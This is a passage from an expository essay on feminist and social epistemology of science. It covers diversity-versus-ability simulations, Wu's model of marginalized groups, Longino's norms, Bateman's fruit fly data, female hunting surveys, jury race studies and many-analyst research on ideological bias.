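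Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value from 1 to 100. Each problem-solver had three numbers from 1 to 12 and looked for better solutions by jumping ahead that many places. Groups of nine random problem-solvers reached an average value of 94.82, against 92.53 for the nine best individuals, and did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

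This result is real but easy to misread, because the "best" individuals were merely lucky. The values were random, so a problem-solver who did well on one circle would do no better than others on the next. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring solutions similar values, skill carried over from one problem to another, and groups of experts usually won. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found another reason for the random groups' success. In nearly half of the cases, the members of a random group together had all twelve possible jumps, so the group could try every one.

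Thompson argues that the random groups' success shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity, because groups she chose for maximum diversity did worse than typical random groups. Grim and colleagues reply that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. Reijula and Kuorikoski accept that the theorem depends on its assumption about diversity, but they think it claims only that a suitable group exists, which can't tell anyone how to build a real team.

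The theorem does illustrate that a person can be valuable to a group because she can make progress where the others get stuck. But people can differ in many ways without having this ability, as Pia does. The kind of task matters too. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research suggests that diversity matters more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems.

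### Hearing more than one is heard

Longino's norm of equality fails when a powerful group ignores what others say. In *Epistemic advantage on the margin* (Wu 2022), also a chapter of a dissertation (Wu 2023), the philosopher Jingyi Wu used a computer model to investigate who loses when this happens. As evidence that it does happen, Wu cites Meera Deo's study of American law professors, in which one woman had counted more than ten times when her colleagues ignored her suggestion and then praised a man for repeating it.

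In the model, people repeatedly choose between two options, such as two ways of lifting a mattress. Everyone knows that the old way works half the time. The new way works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and in fact it works more often. Each person starts with a random degree of confidence that the new way is better, uses whichever way she currently thinks is better, and updates her confidence from the results by Bayes' rule. If she is 70% confident that the new way is better, and it would work 60% of the time if it were better and 40% if it were worse, then after one success her confidence should be:

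(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78

After three failures in a row, her confidence would instead fall to about 41%, and she would go back to the old way. She would learn nothing about the new way from using the old one, so without news from other people she would never discover her mistake.

Wu then divides people into two groups. Members of the marginalized group learn from everyone's results, while members of the dominant group learn only from one another's. The groups are otherwise identical. Wu ran the model 10,000 times for each of many settings, with 3 to 18 people. Members of the marginalized group reached the truth more often and faster, and chose the better option more often along the way.

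This is partly because they had more information. But except on very easy problems, they also reached the truth more often than people with just as much information in a community where everyone listened to everyone. When everyone listens, a run of bad luck with the new way can discourage the whole community at once. In Wu's model, the dominant group doesn't hear about the marginalized group's bad luck, so its members may keep trying the new way. The marginalized group sees their results and can change its mind again. The dominant group and the community as a whole did worse than when everyone listened.

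Wu's results changed with the assumptions. When people had more contact with their own group, the marginalized group was no longer always faster to reach the truth. It still reached the truth more often, even with fewer connections per person than the dominant group. When the dominant group merely gave the marginalized group's evidence less weight, both groups always ended with the same belief, so the marginalized group was right no more often, though it reached that belief sooner.

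Wu presents the model as one possible explanation of how marginalized groups could know better, and points out several limits. The model assumes that both groups investigate the same question, although oppression often means that people face different realities. It includes only two groups, and testing one option reveals nothing about the other. It also assumes that the marginalized group can see the dominant group's evidence, which excluded people often can't. In a commentary on Wu in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kevin Zollman discussed how hard it is to know when such a model applies to a real community.

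The model also gives little support to the standpoint theorists' own explanations of epistemic advantage. Its marginalized group gains an advantage because it listens to others more than they listen to it, and experience, motive and struggle play no part. Powerful people can gain the same kind of advantage. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Wu shows that industrial scientists can do so by reading everyone else's research while withholding their own.

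The model also does not show that more communication is always better. In earlier models, Zollman found that communities with fewer connections reach the truth more slowly but more often, because they don't all give up on a good idea at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this effect largely disappears in larger communities, or when one option is much better than the other. Longino's norms are compatible with some groups working separately for a time, if they eventually hear and answer one another's criticism.

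### Whether every position must be heard

Longino's presumption that any perspective can contribute seems to cover sexist and racist perspectives as well. Her critics can argue as follows:

1. A community is more objective if it responds to criticism from all points of view.
2. Sexism and racism are points of view.
3. Therefore, a community that excludes sexists and racists is less objective than it could be.

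The philosophers Kristen Intemann and Daniel Hicks argue that excluding such positions can be justified on epistemic grounds. Intemann questions the value of unlimited pluralism. In her view, if sustained inquiry has shown that sexist and racist values are unjustified, scientists need not take theories based on those values seriously.

Longino could reply that she only *presumes* that a perspective can contribute, and that people can lose their standing. Someone who keeps repeating that women can't do mathematics and never answers the evidence against it has stopped taking part in the discussion. Someone who refuses to listen to female colleagues also breaks the norm of equality, whatever he believes. Her account therefore allows a community to exclude people for how they behave.

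There is a good epistemic reason to do so, because adding a critic with a different point of view can make a group worse at finding mistakes. Suppose the 20 critics, who each have a 10% chance of noticing an error, are joined by a 21st who is just as perceptive but so abusive that five others leave. The group now has 16 critics, and the chance that at least one of them notices the error falls from 88% to about 81%.

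Another possible reply is that a community can keep a hypothesis, even a sexist one, open to criticism and evidence without inviting its supporters to join. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers female scientists who test whether women are worse than men at mathematics. They have to assume that they can do the calculations themselves, but this doesn't guarantee the answer they want if they let others check their work.

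These replies don't cover a polite racist who listens to everyone and answers each objection with a new argument. Longino would apparently have to let him continue, while Intemann could exclude him because inquiry has already discredited the values behind his theories. Intemann's view would save researchers from repeatedly refuting the same idea. But someone would have to decide which values inquiry has discredited, and they may be protecting their own values. In a related exchange, Ronald Giere told the philosopher Janet Kourany that even philosophers of science were unlikely to agree on which values are socially progressive.

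The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Intemann requires inquiry to come first, so researchers have already given the position a hearing. They could then reasonably stop spending time on it, as they do with other failed theories, and look again if someone brings new evidence. This policy would not have excused the Paris academicians, who dismissed the peasants' reports of meteorites without properly examining them.

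## What case histories and measurements show

Formal models show that mixed groups would find more errors if certain assumptions held, but only observation can show whether real groups do. Pinnick (2008), in *Science Education for Women*, complained that hardly anyone had looked. She took standpoint theorists to claim that more women in science, or more research from women's standpoint, would mean better science. She wrote that they had made this claim for decades without designing a test, following scientists over time or revising the claim. The closest she could find to a test was a 1995 study by Gerhard Sonnert and Gerald Holton, who stressed that they had not shown a causal connection between gender and science.

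Pinnick also thought the claim defeated itself, though this objection is weaker than her demand for evidence. She reasoned that if marginalized people see best, women will lose their advantage as soon as standpoint theory succeeds and they stop being marginalized. But a temporary advantage is not a contradiction. A night porter knows what goes on in a hotel after midnight, and he will stop knowing it if the manager moves him to the day shift.

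### What would count as evidence

Having more women in a science doesn't guarantee more research from women's standpoint, since a standpoint has to be achieved. Researchers who count the women among a paper's authors are measuring social location, so their findings may not apply to standpoints.

"Better science" is also ambiguous, since it can mean asking new questions or answering old ones more accurately. If a department of male physiologists who study lifting hired several women, it might take up back pain in pregnancy, which none of the men had thought of studying. It might also revise its estimate of how much a cleaner can safely lift, perhaps making it more accurate. Comparing the department's work before and after the hiring could show that its questions or answers had changed. To show that the answers had improved, someone would need to determine how much cleaners can safely lift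 without relying on either group's judgment.

Pinnick cared only about results and methods, because philosophers have long accepted that politics may influence which problems researchers choose. This excludes too much, because an error can go unnoticed when nobody asks the question that would reveal it. In 2013, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, whose bodies clear it more slowly than men's. Until someone asked whether women and men needed different doses, doctors had no reason to doubt the dose they were giving women.

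Wylie and colleagues answer critics such as Pinnick by pointing to research in which feminists' "angle of vision" helped to expose errors, raise standards of evidence and produce new insights. But people choose which case histories to tell, and they tend to choose successes, such as Stewart's study of divorce, so a fair test has to include what happened when other scientists checked the feminists' claims.

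### Who asks which questions

The largest measurements concern which questions researchers ask. In *One and a half million medical papers reveal a link between author gender and attention to gender and sex analysis*, Nielsen, Andersen and colleagues (2017) checked which of more than 1.5 million medical papers took sex or gender into account, for instance by examining whether a disease takes a different course in women. Papers with more women among their authors were more likely to do so, even after the team adjusted for country, disease and area of research.

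Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, used software to analyse the text of American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than patents from all-male teams to focus on women's health. This is a relative difference, so the absolute difference may be small. If 10 in every 100 patents from all-male teams had this focus, 13 or 14 in every 100 from all-female teams would.

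Koning and colleagues infer that thousands of inventions for women are missing because so few women get to invent. The inference is plausible, but it assumes that the women who never became inventors would have chosen the same topics as those who did.

Neither team could assign researchers to topics, so the link may run in more than one direction. A professor already planning a study of sex differences may find it easier to recruit women. Women may also choose specialities where such questions are common, and adjusting for broad fields won't fully account for that. Still, the same pattern appears in papers and patents, as one would expect if people draw topics from their own lives.

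Nielsen and Koning counted what researchers studied, but they had no way to count how often those researchers were right. A team that looks for sex differences can find one that isn't there, especially if it compares the sexes on many outcomes.

In *What Knowers Know Well*, Wylie (2011) describes how women in universities investigated their own disadvantage. Researchers had explained women's slow progress in other ways until studies drew attention to the cumulative effect of small, often unintended differences in how colleagues treat women and men. The best-known of these studies is a 1999 report on women in the School of Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The biologist Nancy Hopkins, who led the women behind the report, had measured laboratories with a tape measure to find out whether women had less space than men.

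Small differences are hard to notice at any one stage of a career, but they compound. Suppose that at each of eight stages women are 5% less likely than equally good men to advance. Since 0.95⁸ is about 0.66, they would be about a third less likely to reach the top. Someone who has been through all eight stages has more reason to suspect a pattern than a committee that sees only one.

Hopkins's position gave her a reason to measure, but it did not affect the results, and a sceptical dean could have repeated the measurements. Pinnick had argued that standpoint theory leaves women no facts to show that they are treated unequally. Floor space is such a fact, and a person's own experience can lead her to it.

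### Coy females and Bateman's flies

Darwin thought females were generally less eager than males to mate, and later biologists came to describe females as "coy" in animals from birds to beetles. Kokko and Jennions (2023), in *Is more always better when it comes to mating?*, call it worrying that this seemed to impose Victorian ideas about men and women on other animals.

In 1948 the English geneticist Angus Bateman published an experiment that seemed to explain the difference. He put three or five male fruit flies in a container with an equal number of females. Each adult carried a different visible mutation, such as curly wings. When a young fly had two of these mutations, Bateman could identify both its parents. He counted each adult's mates and offspring from this evidence instead of watching the flies mate. He concluded that males varied more than females in how many mates and offspring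 they had, and that males gained more from extra mates.

In the 1980s the American primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy attacked what she called the myth of the coy female. In India she had seen female langur monkeys leave their troop to solicit males from outside it. She suggested that a male who has mated with a female is less likely to kill her infants later, so females could have good reasons to mate with several males. Haraway's *Primate Visions* has a chapter on Hrdy and another on Jeanne Altmann, who in 1974 had urged field workers to watch each animal for a fixed time, whatever it was doing. Observers who watch whatever catches their eye will record many fights between males, but Altmann's method gives females equal time, whether the observer is a woman or a man.

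Women's arrival in primatology may explain only part of the new interest in females. Biologists were also starting to explain behaviour by its benefits to individuals rather than to groups, which gave both men and women in the field a reason to ask what females gained from their behaviour.

The biologist Patricia Gowaty, who had edited a book on feminism and evolutionary biology, went back to Bateman's method. If each parent passes on its tag half the time, a quarter of the offspring should inherit both tags. In a table that Bateman himself had printed, only 86 of 459 did, or 19%. In 2012 Gowaty and two colleagues published a repetition of the experiment with the same mutations, and Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty (2020), in *Bateman's Data*, give the results for its 8,093 offspring:

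| Tags inherited | Expected share | Share in the repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 29% |
| The father's only | 25% | 30% |
| The mother's only | 25% | 26% |
| Both | 25% | 15% |

Many of the flies with two mutations, which showed who had mated with whom, had evidently died before anyone could count them. If a pair has eight surviving offspring and each has a 25% chance of carrying both mutations, the experimenter will miss the mating about 10% of the time (0.75⁸). If the chance is only 15%, he will miss it about 27% of the time. Bateman therefore counted too many flies as having no mates.

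This shows that Bateman's method could not support his conclusion, though the conclusion might still be true. In 2011 the philosopher and historian Thierry Hoquet found Bateman's handwritten notes on 65 groups of flies. He, Gowaty and the statistician William Bridges tested the data from each group separately. In 27 groups the offspring did not fit the expected quarters. Among the other 38 groups, 34 showed no sex difference in how much the number of offspring varied, and 37 showed none in how much the number of mates varied. Hoquet and colleagues conclude that the data are inconsistent with Bateman's principles.

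That conclusion is too strong for such small groups, most of which had only three flies of each sex. By a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, the variance among three males would have to be 39 times the variance among three females for the difference to be significant. With five of each sex, it would still have to be more than nine times as large. Bateman had avoided this problem by pooling his groups, but that was also a mistake, because flies in separate containers can't compete for mates.

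Better evidence came from other animals. Janicke, Häderer and colleagues (2016), in *Darwinian sex roles confirmed across the animal kingdom*, combined measurements from 66 species and found that sexual selection was stronger in males on average. According to *The logic of conventional and reversed Bateman gradients*, biologists have repeated experiments like Bateman's many times and broadly confirmed his findings. In fruit flies, which Bateman studied, the experiment reported in *A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection* also found stronger selection in males, although chance could explain why males' success varied more when they outnumbered females.

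Another explanation does not depend on Victorian ideas about the sexes. A male produces many small sperm, so the number of eggs he can reach limits how many offspring he has, while a female may get all the sperm she needs from one mating. Henshaw, Jones and Schärer (2022) discuss a formal version of this argument in *Anisogamy explains why males benefit more from additional matings*. They also acknowledge that our view of human sex differences inevitably influences how we see animals.

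Hrdy was right about females, however. *Sexual selection in females and the evolution of polyandry*, which Janicke later co-wrote, analysed many species and found, as Kokko and Jennions report, that females with more mates also tend to have more offspring. Females can gain from extra mates even if males gain more, as they would if an extra mate brought a male ten more offspring and a female three.

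The feminist critics improved some of the answers by finding an error that had been visible in print since 1948 and by recognizing that biologists had underrated what females gain. Those who expected Bateman's general pattern to disappear were wrong. Critics with no declared feminist aim also contributed, including William Sutherland, who showed in 1985 that chance alone could have produced Bateman's results. Finding fault with the experiment therefore did not require a feminist interest, though such an interest seems to have kept people looking for faults.

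### Women who hunt

In 1966 anthropologists held a conference in Chicago called "Man the Hunter", which gave its name to the theory that hunting by men shaped human evolution. In *The Myth of Man the Hunter* (2023), Abigail Anderson, Sophia Chilczuk and colleagues tested the assumption that only men hunted. They began with 391 foraging societies and found explicit information about hunting for 63. Women hunted in 50 of those, or 79%. Among the societies with information about prey size, women hunted large game in about a third.

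There was good reason to suspect that earlier anthropologists had missed something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may let male and female ethnographers into different places and behave differently around each. A man who spends his days with a camp's male hunters, for example, may never see what the women catch.

But the 63 societies were not a random sample. If ethnographers are more likely to mention who hunts when women do, societies with female hunters will be overrepresented. The survey had no information about the other 328 societies, so the true share of societies with female hunters could be anywhere from 13% (50 of 391), if women hunted in none of those 328, to 97%, if they hunted in all of them.

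Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues (2024) went back to the sources for their reply, *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real*. They found that the sample was biased and that the survey team had coded many societies wrongly. They also objected to the conclusions people drew about who does which work. The 79% figure is the share of societies in which women hunted at all, and it is little guide to how much they hunted. If women made one in every hundred hunting trips in all 63 societies, the figure would be 100%, even though men made 99% of the trips.

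Everyone in this dispute accepts that some women hunt. Agta women in the Philippines, for example, hunted wild pigs and deer with bows and dogs, and that case alone refutes the claim that women never hunt. Venkataraman and colleagues welcome the correction of that misconception. They maintain that men do most of the hunting in foraging societies, and the survey gives no reason to doubt this.

They also accuse Anderson's team of projecting Western ideas about the value of work onto other people by treating hunting as the job that counts. Feminists had made much the same complaint about the original theory. In the 1970s the anthropologist Sally Slocum criticized it for ignoring gathering, which supplies many foragers with most of their food. A feminist perspective led Slocum to study women's gathering and Anderson's team to study women's hunting, but it did not settle how much women brought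 home in either case. To find that out, researchers would have to record trips and catches in societies chosen without regard to whether women hunt there.

### Mixed juries

Unlike a case history, an experiment can show what would have happened with different people involved, because the experimenter decides who is in each group. Sommers (2006), in *On racial diversity and group decision making*, showed about 200 people a summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault and had them deliberate in juries of six. Some juries were all white, while others had four white members and two Black members.

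| Average per jury | All-white | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 38 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Facts of the case mentioned | 26 | 30 |
| Factual errors | 7 | 4 |

The mixed juries made fewer errors even though their longer discussions gave them more opportunities to make mistakes. Sommers could count errors because the trial summary showed what the witnesses had said, so the mixed juries' answers can be called more accurate in this respect, as well as different.

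White jurors mentioned more facts and made fewer errors when they sat on mixed juries, so the improvement didn't come only from what Black jurors knew. Even before anyone had spoken, white jurors on mixed juries were less inclined to convict, which can't have been a response to anything a Black juror had told them. Perhaps they paid closer attention because they expected to have to defend their opinions. That would support Longino's view that critics who differ make people more careful, but it would not show that the Black jurors had better access to the facts.

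Sommers had no independent way to determine whether the defendant was guilty, so the mixed juries' greater leniency is not evidence that they were more accurate. Anyone who wants to rank standpoints by their record, as Cormick does, could use the count of errors but not the votes. The study also used a single trial, in which race was an obvious issue. Two chemists of different races might analyse a water sample no better than two of the same race.

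Real trials give similar results. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, studied felony trials in Florida. When the jury pool was all white, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared. Chance largely determines who turns up for jury service on a given day, so the cases should have been similar for both kinds of pool. If a different pool would have led to a different verdict on the same evidence, one of those verdicts would have been wrong, though the conviction rates don't show which.

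### One data set, many answers

A difference between two groups' results may have nothing to do with their perspectives. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (*Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to show a red card to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to odds nearly three times as high. The median was about 1.3 times as high. The analysts' prior beliefs did not explain the spread.

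Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a similar study on a politically charged question. They gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams would be co-authors whatever they found, so they had little to gain from a striking result. Of 1,253 estimates, about a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for different measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, found support for it in 23, and in 12 thought the data could not settle the matter.

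Breznau and colleagues recorded more than a hundred of the teams' decisions, along with the teams' expertise and attitudes to immigration. Together, these factors explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. The rest came from combinations of small choices that the organizers could not trace.

Part of the spread reflects differences in what the teams tested, rather than disagreement about one fact. Engzell (2023) points out in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because the data included two main measures of immigration and questions about six kinds of policy. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions. One team could then report a fall and another no change, and both would be right about what they had measured. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted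 to reproduce an ordinary situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable, rather than find the best test of the hypothesis.

Analysts also disagree on less political subjects. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams prepared the images the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably.

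These studies provide a baseline that single comparisons lack. Suppose a team sympathetic to hotel cleaners estimates from some records that heavy mattresses raise the risk of injury by 30%, and a team sympathetic to managers estimates 10%. If teams with the same sympathies usually differ by 20 points too, their sympathies aren't needed to explain the gap. Detecting the effect of a perspective requires many teams on each side.

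### Researchers' views and their results

The organizers of the many-team immigration study asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The organizers found no significant link between these attitudes and the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and concluded that there was a link.

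| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimated effect on support | −0.019 | −0.008 | +0.014 |
| Average quality score from other researchers | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The average results of pro- and anti-immigration teams differ very little. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.085 and became statistically significant. They traced about two-thirds of the adjusted gap to five choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or the number arriving each year.

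They also explained that the earlier analysis could have missed the effect because it compared teams while holding their research decisions constant. Suppose that researchers who favour managers count only accepted insurance claims as injuries, while those who favour cleaners count all pain. If we compare only researchers who use the same definition, their sympathies will seem to make no difference, because they affected the results through the choice of definition.

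Other researchers in the experiment had scored each team's methods without seeing its results. They gave teams with strong views on either side lower scores than moderate teams. This may mean that strong views lead to worse methods, but Borjas and Breznau accept that the referees may have preferred conventional methods, and an unusual method is sometimes more accurate.

The main result has not held up well. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but found that 80 estimates from four teams had effectively dropped out of the comparison. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, this happened because of how Borjas and Breznau had classified disciplines. They compared teams within the same category, so a team alone in its category had no comparison group.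 The four teams' results went against the supposed effect, and the effect was no longer significant once Auspurg and Brüderl included them.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny any coding error and stand by their conclusions. They ran 883 alternative analyses and found an effect in 88% of them, by a fairly lenient standard of significance. Their critics, Auspurg and Brüderl, ran 84 and found no effect in 81, the exceptions being the disputed analysis and two close variants. Like the participants in the experiment, the two pairs of researchers reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

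The critics have the better case, since a result that depends on leaving out four of 71 teams is weak evidence, especially when the unadjusted averages hardly differ. But the critics haven't shown that researchers' views make no difference. With only nine anti-immigration teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some researchers may also have hidden their opposition to immigration, as Borjas and Breznau suggest, because the organizers would see their answers.

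It isn't even clear which result a supporter of immigration would have wanted. A reader's comment under the blog post mentions libertarians who favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for social programmes. They would welcome the same finding as many of immigration's opponents. A better experiment would recruit similar numbers of researchers from each side, ask them all in advance which result they hoped for, and record every analysis they tried, including the ones they abandoned.
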